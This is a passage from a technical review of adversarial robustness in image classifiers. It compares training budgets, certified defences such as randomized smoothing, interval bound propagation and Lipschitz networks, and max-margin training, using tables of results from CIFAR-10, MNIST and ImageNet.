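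Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, attacked a different network trained with PGD at 8/255 and measured accuracies of 45.9% at 9/255, 30.3% at 13/255 and 17.0% at 17/255. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, reported 53% at 8/255, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255 for a larger network trained at 8/255. A specialist still has some robustness at twice its training budget but practically none at four times.

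About half of the test images already have an adversarial example within the training budget of 8/255. For the other half, the distance to the nearest adversarial example varies widely. The decline is therefore gradual, because each increase in the attack budget lets the attacker succeed on a few more images.

The results for two simpler datasets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), differ from those for CIFAR-10. The table shows Shaeiri and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, along with a Fashion-MNIST result from *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026). Durgule trained a network with only two convolutional layers on a loss that weights clean and attacked images equally.

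| Dataset | Training budget | No attack | Attack at training budget | Over-budget attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98% | 91% | 15% at 0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 86.02% | 72.98% | 8.35% at 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% at 16/255 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by 34 points as the attack budget rises from 0 to 8/255, and by another 35 as it rises to 16/255. On MNIST, accuracy falls by only 7 points between 0 and 0.3, then drops sharply, by 76 points, between 0.3 and 0.4. Fashion-MNIST accuracy also falls much faster above the training budget than below it, by 65 points compared with 13. Durgule tested only two attack budgets, so the drop might be sudden or spread over the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.2.

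A theorem by Shaeiri and colleagues may explain why accuracy on MNIST drops so suddenly as the attack budget grows. It applies to inputs with only two possible values, such as images made of purely black and white pixels. The best robust classifier under an L-infinity budget first rounds each value to the nearer of the two, then compares the result with each class's typical pattern. If black is 0 and white is 1, changes smaller than 0.5 never alter the rounding, so the attack has no effect. At 0.5 the classifier can do no better than guess. Most MNIST pixels are close to black or white, so a network trained at 0.3 may learn a similar kind of rounding that tolerates changes of 0.3 but not much more. Its accuracy would then drop shortly above 0.3, although Shaeiri and colleagues did not test this explanation. Photographs contain many intermediate values, so rounding would destroy much of the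 information needed to classify them.

The measured fall in accuracy as the budget grows also depends on how thoroughly the attacker searches. Wang and Zhang (2018), in *Bilateral Adversarial Training*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network at a fixed budget of 8/255. Its accuracy was 51.2% after 7 rounds of PGD and 47.2% after 100. This 4-point drop is about the same as the drop from raising the budget by 1/255 in the experiments above.

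Weak attacks overstate accuracy most at large budgets. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiment, the PGD-trained network scores 70.9% against the one-step Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) and 70.5% against PGD at 3/255. At 17/255, it scores 31.5% against FGSM and 17.0% against PGD. Testing only with FGSM would make the network seem nearly twice as accurate against over-budget attacks as it is.

Results from black-box attacks need the same caution. Black-box attackers cannot compute the network's own gradients, so an adversarially trained network can keep much of its accuracy against them above its training budget, even if white-box PGD with perturbations of the same size would succeed on most images. Black-box accuracy is the relevant measure for a defender who can keep the model secret and limit queries, but it offers little reassurance if the weights are public or might leak.

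### The price of a larger training budget

Since underestimating the attack does so much harm, a defender might want to train at a very large budget. Teymourian and colleagues tested training budgets up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10. They compared four methods that save computation by using one gradient step for each training attack, instead of the many used in standard adversarial training. N-FGSM adds extra random noise before the step, MultiGrad omits unreliable parts of the gradient, and ATAS and SORA adjust the step size during training. SORA, which Teymourian and colleagues propose, shortens the step when the gradient changes quickly along it.

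Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy against ten rounds of PGD. Teymourian and colleagues do not state the attack's budget, but the values are consistent with an attack at each network's own training budget.

| Method | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 | Trained at 12/255 | Trained at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.6 / 61.5 | 87.3 / 41.9 | 86.9 / 12.1 | 83.9 / 8.9 |
| MultiGrad | 87.6 / 66.5 | 80.6 / 43.3 | 73.5 / 36.7 | 74.9 / 0.0 |
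| N-FGSM | 87.4 / 66.4 | 79.1 / 48.7 | 69.4 / 37.5 | 61.2 / 29.2 |
| SORA | 87.9 / 66.9 | 79.9 / 48.6 | 72.2 / 37.3 | 67.7 / 27.1 |

N-FGSM and SORA still work at 16/255, but their clean accuracy is 26 and 20 points lower, respectively, than at 4/255. MultiGrad has no robust accuracy at 16/255, and ATAS is already failing at 12/255, where its results vary widely between training runs. A defender who checked only clean accuracy would miss these failures, since MultiGrad's is slightly higher at 16/255 than at 12/255.

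In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained with one-step attacks learns to resist those attacks but loses its robustness to PGD, often within a single pass through the training data. Teymourian and colleagues found a pattern in such networks that they call epsilon overfitting. A network trained with plain FGSM at 8/255 has 38% accuracy against FGSM at 3/255, 91% at 5/255 and 58% at 9/255, while its accuracy against PGD never exceeds 0.2%. Such a network is not robust even to perturbations smaller than its training budget, because training used perturbations of only one size along one direction, and the decision boundary shifted around those points without protecting the space in between.

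The failures of ATAS and MultiGrad come from the one-step shortcut, so a network may still be able to learn to resist 16/255. But training with full PGD is also difficult at large budgets. Shaeiri and colleagues found that when they trained from random weights at a large budget (above about 0.35 on MNIST), the training loss hardly fell. They avoided this by training at a smaller budget first, then continuing for five more epochs at the larger one.

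On CIFAR-10, extending an 8/255 network to 16/255 in this way gave 75% clean accuracy and 32% accuracy against attacks of 16/255. Extending it to 32/255 gave only 33% clean accuracy. The network extended to 32/255 was worse than the one extended to 16/255 at every attack size up to 16/255. It was better only at 32/255, where it scored 16% and the other network scored 10%, the same as random guessing.

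Training at larger budgets also reduces accuracy on unattacked images with noise or simulated bad weather. On a standard set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Sridhar and colleagues measured 82.0% for their 2/255 specialist, 75.5% for the 8/255 specialist and 69.4% for the 12/255 specialist. Their undefended network scored 66.0%, so training at 2/255 improved accuracy by 16 percentage points, but training at 12/255 improved it by only 3.4.

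Above a certain budget, high measured accuracy indicates a flawed evaluation. No network can beat guessing at an L-infinity budget of 0.5, yet an MNIST network whose training Shaeiri and colleagues extended to that budget scored 80% against the PGD settings used in training. Smaller steps and 1,000 rounds lowered its accuracy to 30%, and steps along the gradient itself, rather than its sign, lowered it to between 14% and 20%. The network had learned to make a weak attack fail. The same stronger attacks did not noticeably reduce the accuracy of their 0.4 network.

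### Training slightly above the expected budget

Training at a budget modestly larger than the expected attack can be worthwhile. Sridhar and colleagues call this overdesigning and recommend raising the training budget until accuracy against the expected attack begins to fall on held-out images. For four attack sizes, the table compares their ResNet-18 specialist trained at the matching budget with the best of the 13 specialists and with the 12/255 specialist.

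| Attack | Matched specialist | Best specialist | 12/255 specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 77.9% | 79.1% (trained at 4/255) | 71.0% |
| 4/255 | 65.5% | 68.5% (trained at 8/255) | 65.2% |
| 6/255 | 55.6% | 59.1% (trained at 10/255) | 59.0% |
| 8/255 | 48.8% | 52.5% (trained at 12/255) | 52.5% |

Against attacks of 2/255, doubling the training budget gains about one point, but multiplying it by six loses about seven. Against attacks of 8/255, the network trained at the largest budget tested does best, so the optimal budget could be even larger.

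In this experiment, clean accuracy barely reflects the harm from training at too large a budget. The 8/255 and 12/255 specialists score 84.6% and 83.5% on clean images, a difference of about one point, but the difference grows to almost six points under an attack of only 2/255.

Overdesigning's advantage over the matched specialist is probably smaller than the table suggests. At 2/255, Hou and Liu found the matched specialist ahead, with 79.3%, slightly better than the best network of Sridhar and colleagues. The low-budget networks in the earlier study appear to be undertrained, and a weak matched specialist makes overdesigning look better. The undefended network reaches only 85.6% on clean images, compared with 95.1% in the newer study, and the 2/255 specialist reaches 88.8%, compared with 91.1%. At 4/255, however, the 8/255 specialist beat the matched one in both studies.

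The other datasets also give some support for training at a larger budget than the attack's. On Fashion-MNIST, Durgule found that the network trained at 0.2 beat the network trained at 0.1 against attacks of 0.1, by 75.3% to 73.0%, and lost only 1.6 points of clean accuracy. Shaeiri and colleagues found that extending a CIFAR-10 network's training from 8/255 to 16/255 raised its accuracy against attacks of 8/255 from 53% to 56%, but lowered clean accuracy by 12 points. That trade would benefit only a defender who expects attacks on most inputs.

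A likely reason for the benefit is the gap between training and test accuracy that Yang and colleagues found in adversarially trained networks. A network may resist changes of 4/255 to its training images but misclassify new images after smaller changes. Training at 6/255 or 8/255 leaves a margin for this drop in robustness.

Experiments with SORA's settings show how quickly a training margin above the nominal budget stops helping. SORA does not clip its training perturbations to the nominal budget, so at a budget of 8/255 many input values change by more than 8/255. Teymourian and colleagues varied the maximum step size on CIFAR-10 and attacked the resulting models with ten rounds of PGD.

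| Maximum training step | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the budget | 84.0% | 45.7% |
| 2 times the budget | 79.8% | 48.7% |
| 2.5 times the budget | 75.9% | 49.4% |

Each increase lowers clean accuracy by about four points. The first raises robust accuracy by three points, and the second by less than one. These figures also mean that two networks described as "trained at 8/255" may have been trained on perturbations of quite different sizes, which complicates any comparison between methods.

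### When the change alters the true label

Adversarial training assumes that the original label remains correct everywhere within the budget. If the budget is large enough to turn one class into another, the network learns to ignore changes that should change its prediction. Researchers call the resulting errors invariance-based, because the network's label stays the same when the true label changes. An ordinary adversarial example instead changes the network's label without changing the true one.

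Suppose a faint stroke of brightness 0.3 closes the loop of a handwritten 9. Erasing it changes the image by 0.3 in the L-infinity norm and leaves what most people would read as a 4. Training at a budget of 0.3 may include this altered image with the label 9, which teaches the network to ignore the stroke. Someone could then alter a number on a form so that people read the new digit while the software still reads the old one.

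Robust accuracy cannot reveal the problem, because the test compares the network's answer with the original label and so counts the mistaken "9" as correct. People have to relabel the altered images to find such errors.

Shaeiri and colleagues give the simplest mathematical case. Two equally common inputs from different classes lie at most ε apart. When there is no attacker, the best classifier labels both correctly, but the best robust classifier gives both the same label and so mislabels one of them even without an attack.

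Yang and colleagues found that the closest differently labelled images are about 24/255 apart in SVHN and about 54/255 apart in CIFAR-10. A network that kept every SVHN label fixed within 24/255 would have to give the same label to pictures of two different digits. These figures are upper limits on a safe budget, because an attacker can create images that appear in no dataset, and a smaller change may be enough to make people see another class.

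In practice, researchers choose a budget that seems too small to change the true labels. Teymourian and colleagues lowered theirs from 8/255 to 3/255 for greyscale images of kidney cells, partly to avoid changing the labels, but they did not measure the budget at which the labels begin to change.

Shaeiri and colleagues displayed attacks of a very large size, 0.45, on MNIST networks and observed that the attack on the network trained at 0.4 erased the digit more precisely than the attack on the network trained at 0.3. Once the digit is gone, the network is no longer wrong to abandon the original label. A defender choosing a training budget therefore has to consider both how large a change the attacker might make and how large a change leaves the correct answer intact. Training beyond the second limit teaches the network wrong answers, however strong the attacker is.

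### Defences whose budget curves cross

The curves in the matrix of specialists cross because a network trained at a small budget is more accurate than one trained at a large budget against small attacks, but less accurate against large ones. Curves can also cross when all the networks have the same nominal training budget. Teymourian and colleagues used a dozen methods to train networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, then attacked them with PGD at five sizes. The table shows three of the methods. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on a clean image and its attacked version.

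| Method | 3/255 | 5/255 | 9/255 | 13/255 | 17/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 74.3% | 60.8% | 36.6% | 16.6% | 6.2% |
| PGD training | 70.5% | 63.1% | 45.9% | 30.3% | 17.0% |
| TRADES | 69.1% | 61.2% | 45.9% | 32.6% | 20.1% |

ATAS leads the others by almost four points against attacks of size 3/255 but is already last at 5/255. PGD training and TRADES differ by only seven test images at 9/255, so they would look equal if tested only at that size. But PGD training does better against smaller attacks, and TRADES leads by about three points at 17/255. A defender worried about over-budget attacks would therefore prefer TRADES, though the usual test near 8/255 does not show this advantage. The order might change under AutoAttack.

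Small differences between defences deserve less attention. Teymourian and colleagues write that SORA adapts better than its rivals to attacks of different sizes, but in their results N-FGSM stays within 1.4 points of SORA at all five sizes.

Averaging over several budgets does not remove the problem, because the average depends on which budgets the researcher includes. Hou and Liu average over 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, which puts their 4/255 specialist ahead of the 8/255 specialist by 70.6% to 69.8%. An average over only 4/255 and 8/255 would put the 8/255 specialist ahead by 54.4% to 51.0%. An equally weighted average assumes that each chosen budget is equally likely, and the first average gives four-fifths of its weight to budgets of 4/255 or less.

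## Certified defences inside and beyond their guaranteed radius

Attacks such as PGD give only an upper bound on a classifier's robustness. A certified defence returns a label and a certified radius for each input, with a proof that no change smaller than that radius, in a stated norm, can alter the label. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. It is a lower bound on accuracy under the strongest possible attack of that size.

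A certificate proves that the predicted label is constant within the certified radius, but not that it is correct. For example, a classifier that labels every image "cat" has an unlimited certified radius for every image, but its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 10% at every radius. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) therefore recommends always reading certified accuracy alongside clean accuracy.

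In deployment, the defender computes the certified radius around the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If the radius is 0.5 and the attacker moved the image by less than 0.5, the classifier would have given the original the same label. If the attacker moved it further, the label may be wrong and still have a large certified radius.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can add a certificate to any classifier, called the base classifier. The defender makes many copies of the input and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value in each copy. The base classifier labels each noisy copy, and the most common label is the final prediction.

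Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the standard guarantee. If a noisy copy receives the winning label with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then no change with an L2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the outcome of the vote. Here Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p.

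| Noise level | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| σ = 1.00 | 1.28 | 2.33 |

An attacker with an L2 budget of 1 can change one colour value from 0 to 255 or a thousand values by 8 each. The table overstates the benefit of large σ because p usually falls as the noise grows. Heavy noise hides the object, so the base classifier makes more mistakes.

The proof finds the worst base classifier consistent with p. An attack of length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. The worst classifier has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the shift, and its probability of giving the original label falls from p to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − r/σ). With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, at least 68% of noisy copies keep their label after an attack of length 0.2. This lower bound falls to 50% at length 0.32, which is the certified radius.

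Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Sampling also limits the radius to about 3.8σ, because the lower bound on p is only about 0.99993 even if all 100,000 copies receive the same label.

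A working system would use far fewer copies for everyday predictions. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, and the system abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make abstentions much more common without leaving the certified radius. In the example above, an attack of length 0.30 may leave only 53% of noisy copies correctly classified. A sample of 100 cannot reliably distinguish that from a tie, so the system abstains even though the true majority hasn't changed.

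### The noise level as an implicit budget

Cohen and colleagues trained a separate base classifier on CIFAR-10 for each of four noise levels. The table gives certified accuracy in percent, with the best result at each radius in bold. The last column gives the 3.8σ limit.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | **83** | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
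| 0.25 | 77 | **61** | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 66 | 55 | **43** | **32** | **22** | 14 | 8 | 1.91 |
| 1.00 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | **22** | **17** | **14** | 3.81 |

The procedure does not use ε, but each σ suits a particular range of radii, much as each specialist suited a range of attack budgets. A defender who picks σ = 0.12 certifies nothing at a radius of 0.5, and one who picks σ = 1 loses 36 points of clean accuracy. The choice of σ also affects training, because the base classifier must learn to recognise noisy images. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy fell when the training noise differed from σ, and that too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

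Later methods certify more images but still require the same choice. One of them removes most of the noise with a diffusion model, a network trained to recover images from noise, and then applies an ordinary classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) measured this method as a baseline. On ImageNet with σ = 0.5, it raised clean accuracy from the 57% achieved in 2019 to 74%, and certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 37% to 52%. At a radius of 2, neither version certifies any images. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy rose from 42% to 57% at a radius of 0.5 but remained zero at a radius of 1.

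These L2 guarantees are also too small, for most images, to cover the usual L-infinity budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, an L2 certificate needs a radius of 1.74 to rule out every attack within that budget. At a radius of 1.75, the best fixed noise level in Sun and colleagues' experiment certifies 7.3% of images, fewer than the roughly 10% certified by a classifier that labels every image "cat".

### What can happen past the radius

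Beyond the certified radius, the classifier may fail immediately or never. Cohen and colleagues prove that both cases occur.

When the base classifier is linear, smoothing leaves it unchanged, and the certified radius equals the exact distance to the decision boundary. An attacker who goes slightly further in the right direction always succeeds.

For the opposite case, suppose inputs are single numbers and the base classifier outputs A everywhere except between −0.61 and 0.61, where it outputs B. With σ = 1 and an input of 0, 54% of noisy copies fall outside this interval, so the smoothed classifier outputs A with a certified radius of only 0.1. But moving the input in either direction puts more copies outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier outputs A for every input, and no attack of any size can change its output.

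The certificate cannot distinguish these cases because it uses only p, σ and the distance. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives the resulting lower and upper bounds on the label's probability, which hold for any network architecture. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, an attack of length 0.5 leaves between 24% and 99.9% of noisy copies with their original label, so it may or may not change the vote. Cohen and colleagues prove that certifying a larger radius requires more information about the network, because for every longer attack some base classifier with the same probabilities would change its label.

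A certified accuracy of zero therefore means that nobody has proved anything at that radius. In the table above, the zeros for σ = 0.25 from a radius of 1 onwards follow from the sampling limit of 0.95 and would appear even if the classifier resisted every attack. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* reports a gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for a related defence that also relies on random noise. Its CIFAR-10 models had no certified accuracy at a radius of 0.2, but kept more than 50% accuracy after 100 rounds of PGD at an L2 budget of 0.5. The difference may reflect real robustness that the proof misses or adversarial examples that PGD misses. PGD is a doubtful guide for defences that vote over noise because, as Cohen and colleagues point out, the average loss it maximises on a smoothed classifier does not decide the vote.

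### Training with interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies a network by calculating how far a permitted change could move each number inside it. The calculation starts from a box containing every input within an L-infinity distance ε of the original. If the inputs to a layer with weights W and offsets b lie within ρ of a centre μ, the layer's outputs lie within ρ′ of a new centre μ′, where

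$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad \rho' = |W|\,\rho$$

and |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Take a unit that computes 2x₁ − x₂, where both inputs are 0.5 and ε is 0.1. Its output is centred at 0.5 and can move by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so it lies between 0.2 and 0.8. For an activation function that never decreases, the defender applies the function to both ends of the interval. At the last layer, if the lowest possible lead of the winning class over every other class is positive, no attack within ε can change the label.

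IBP's bounds are valid but often loose. If two units both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next unit subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0. IBP treats the copies as independent and returns an interval from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate across layers, and in a deep network the final intervals may be too wide to certify anything.

The remedy is to train the network to keep its intervals narrow. This requires an extra term in the training loss that rewards tight bounds, as *Position* (2025), a critique of certified defences, explains. The trainer computes those bounds for a box of a chosen size, so IBP training is a budget-specific defence, like adversarial training. As with adversarial training, preparing for a larger budget can reduce clean accuracy, but an IBP-trained network must also be easy to analyse as well as robust. Convex relaxation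 encloses the possible outputs in a tighter shape than a box, but it applies less generally. IBP remains the usual starting point, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as the core of all recent leading methods for certified training.

After training, the defender can run the check for boxes of other sizes. A certificate at ε covers every smaller budget, and a search over box sizes finds the largest one that passes for each input. Cohen and colleagues ran such a search on three existing CIFAR-10 networks trained with convex relaxation at L2 budgets of roughly 0.04, 0.14 and 0.56. Randomized smoothing with the same small architecture certified more images than these networks did at all but the smallest radii. Cohen and colleagues attribute this to convex relaxation training, which constrains the network so heavily that many of its weights become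 zero.

### Lipschitz-bounded networks

A function has Lipschitz constant K if its output never changes by more than K times the change in its input. For a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of a score f(x), this gives a certificate immediately. An attacker has to move the score all the way to zero, so the label is safe within an L2 radius of

$$R = \frac{|f(x)|}{K}$$

With K = 1, inputs with scores of 0.3 and 0.9 have certified radii of 0.3 and 0.9. With more than two classes, the defender calculates a radius for the winning class against each other class and keeps the smallest. Multiplying every score by ten would not increase the radius, because K would also grow tenfold.

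It is hard to find a small K that is also a valid bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The defender can multiply the constants of the individual layers, but the product may greatly exceed the true constant. Suppose one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every distance unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 4 and the certified radius shrinks by a factor of four. Designers avoid this by building layers from orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing any length. Each of these layers has a constant of exactly 1, so the product is also 1.

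Of the certified defences here, this is the closest to budget-agnostic. Each input's radius depends on its own margin, and the defender does not set a box size or noise level to compute it. The certificate is deterministic, and *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that computing it takes only one pass through the network.

Training still depends on a budget, however, because the designer must choose how large a margin to train for. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled Lipschitz-bounded networks to two billion parameters. For ImageNet they trained separate models for radii of 36/255 (about 0.14) and 1, setting the maximum training radius at 1.5 times the test radius. Their largest model for the small radius has a clean accuracy of 57.0% and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36/255. The one for the large radius has a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified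 accuracy of 22.4% at a radius of 1. Training for wider margins thus lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

The budget curves of Lipschitz-bounded networks can also cross. The table gives percentages on CIFAR-10 for LipNeXt networks of different sizes and for AOL, an earlier design. "Synthetic" means Hu and colleagues added diffusion-generated images to the training set.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
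|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, 136 million parameters | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LipNeXt, 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LipNeXt, 256 million, synthetic | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, synthetic | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Without synthetic images, AOL is best at 108/255 and worst everywhere else. The larger LipNeXt network beats the smaller one on clean images and at 36/255 but falls behind at 72/255, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With synthetic images, the ranking is the same at every radius, with the largest network first. This fits the argument that part of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy comes from too few training images.

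At large radii, smoothing is still well ahead. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, the diffusion-based method with σ = 0.5 certifies 52.4% of images and has a clean accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 22.4% and 41.0% for LipNeXt. The two methods are trained differently, as the diffusion-based method combines an off-the-shelf classifier with an off-the-shelf diffusion model. It also needs thousands of passes through the network for each certificate, which still has a small probability of being wrong.

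### Choosing the noise for each input

Some images tolerate heavy noise and others do not, so a single noise level σ is wrong for many of them. Choosing σ separately for each input would help, but it breaks the usual proof. That proof compares noisy copies of the original image with noisy copies of the attacked image and assumes the same σ for both. If σ depends on the input, an attacker can make a small change that leads the system to select a different σ, and the certificate no longer applies.

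Earlier attempts paid heavily for a valid proof. Some allowed σ to vary only slightly from place to place. Others stored a region with a fixed σ around each test input, which made the answer for one input depend on the inputs that came before it. Sun and colleagues prove that σ may vary in any way at all, provided that it stays constant within the radius being certified. Their system, Dual RS, uses smoothing twice:

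1. A first network votes, over noisy copies of the input, on which σ to use from a short list. The vote has its own certified radius, within which the choice of σ cannot change.
2. A second network classifies the input by randomized smoothing with the chosen σ, which gives another certified radius.
3. The system reports the smaller radius. Each step may fail with probability 0.05%, so the total chance of error stays within 0.1%.

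If the choice of σ is certified up to a radius of 0.6 and the label up to 0.9, the overall certified radius is 0.6. Sun and colleagues train the first network to select noise levels that give large radii, using an approximate certified radius calculated for each training image at every σ on the list. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing.

The table shows their results on ImageNet, along with those of Multiscale, an earlier method that tries noise levels in turn and keeps the largest that certifies the input. The last column gives the most points by which each method trails the better fixed σ at any of the five radii.

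| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| Multiscale | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 | 11.4 |
| Dual RS | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | 7.0 |

At every radius, one of the fixed noise levels certifies more images than Dual RS, so a defender who knows the attacker's budget is better off with a fixed σ. Dual RS is useful when the budget is unknown, because it never falls more than 7 points behind the better fixed level. Part of this advantage comes from fine-tuning, which Sun and colleagues applied to the Dual RS classifier but not to the fixed-σ models. Without fine-tuning, Dual RS falls up to 12 points behind, which is still less than the largest shortfall of either fixed level.

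On CIFAR-10, the case for Dual RS is weaker. A fixed σ of 0.5 certifies more images than the fine-tuned Dual RS system at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.25, and has higher clean accuracy (73.5% against 70.5%). Dual RS does better at 1.75, a radius too large for σ = 0.5 to certify with the number of samples used, but it certifies only 8.8% of images there, fewer than the 10% that a classifier predicting the same class for every image would certify.

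The designer still has to supply the list of noise levels, so the implicit budget now lies in that list instead of in a single σ. Sun and colleagues used 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 and 1.0 for ImageNet, and found that the list strongly affects which radii the system favours.

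## Experiments on training without a fixed budget

The specialists described earlier each trained at one ε for every image, but images differ in how much they can change and still be recognisable. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) shows a CIFAR-10 bird that a change of 8/255 can turn into something like a deer, and a deer that stays recognisable under much larger changes. A training budget of 8/255 is too large for the first image and too small for the second. Several methods therefore vary the budget from image to image, and others train without attacked images.

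### Max-margin training

Max-margin adversarial (MMA) training replaces ε with a distance measured for each image. Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *MMA Training*, define an image's margin as the size of the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel it, which is the distance a minimum-norm attack looks for. They then train the network to enlarge the margins:

$$\min_\theta\; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{correct}} \max\big(0,\; d_{\max}-d_\theta(x_i,y_i)\big) \;+\; \beta \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{wrong}} J_\theta(x_j,y_j)$$

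The first sum is over the images the network labels correctly, and d<sub>θ</sub> is the margin. The second sum is over the mislabelled images, where J is an ordinary classification loss and β sets its weight. The constant d<sub>max</sub> caps the margin. If d<sub>max</sub> is 32/255, an image with a margin of 5/255 adds 27/255 to the first sum, and one with a margin of 40/255 adds nothing.

The margin is the result of a search, so the trainer cannot simply differentiate it like an ordinary loss. Ding and colleagues prove that there is a way round this. If the trainer finds the nearest point at which the label changes and takes a suitably small step to lower the loss there, the boundary moves outwards and the margin grows. Each update works as follows:

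1. Label a batch of images. Train on the mislabelled ones without altering them.
2. Run PGD on each correctly labelled image, at the margin recorded for it in the previous pass.
3. Search along the direction that PGD found for the point where the label changes, by repeatedly halving an interval. Record the distance as the image's new margin.
4. If the margin is below d<sub>max</sub>, add that boundary point to the batch with the correct label.
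5. Update the network to lower the loss at the boundary points and, with half as much weight, on the unaltered images.

Ding and colleagues added the unaltered images in step 5 because the loss otherwise became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding the boundary.

### Why a fixed budget can leave small margins small

Adversarial training at a fixed ε lowers the highest loss within distance ε of an image. Whether this enlarges the image's margin, which is its distance to the decision boundary, depends on whether ε or the margin is larger. The loss here is the highest wrong-class score minus the true class's score, so it is negative when the label is correct and zero at the boundary.

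Suppose an image has a margin of 12/255 and training uses perturbations of up to 8/255. The worst loss within 8/255 is negative, and an update that lowers it keeps it negative, so the margin stays above 8/255. Training therefore raises a lower bound on the margin, but the margin itself could still shrink, say from 12/255 to 9/255.

For an image with a margin of 3/255, the worst loss within 8/255 is positive, say 5. An update that reduces it to 4 may lower the worst loss at every distance and move the boundary out to 4/255. Or it may lower the loss at 8/255 but raise it close to the image, which moves the boundary in to 2/255. Both updates reduce the training objective by the same amount. Training increases the distance at which the worst loss reaches 5, which is only an upper bound on the margin. The bound is exact only when ε equals the margin, which MMA is designed to achieve for every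 image.

Ding and colleagues checked this on 500 CIFAR-10 training images with L2 budgets. After PGD training at 2.5, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with a cap of 3. The theorem may also explain why training from random weights fails at large budgets, since nearly every margin starts close to zero. When they used PGD training at an L-infinity budget of 24/255, the network did no better than guessing. When they raised ε gradually to the same budget over the first 50 epochs, it reached 58.4% accuracy on clean images and 23.8% under attack at 16/255.

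### How MMA performs across budgets

Ding and colleagues trained 32 CIFAR-10 networks. They tested each network by attacking every image 320 times, with ten PGD runs against that network and ten against each of the others. An image counted as correct only if every attack failed. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
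| PGD at 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 26.6 | 12.3 | 4.7 |
| PGD at 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 33.6 | 22.7 | 13.4 |
| MMA, cap 12/255 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 24.1 | 11.5 | 4.3 |
| MMA, cap 20/255 | 86.6 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 29.8 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
| MMA, cap 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 31.5 | 18.9 | 10.2 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 33.0 | 18.2 | 8.3 |

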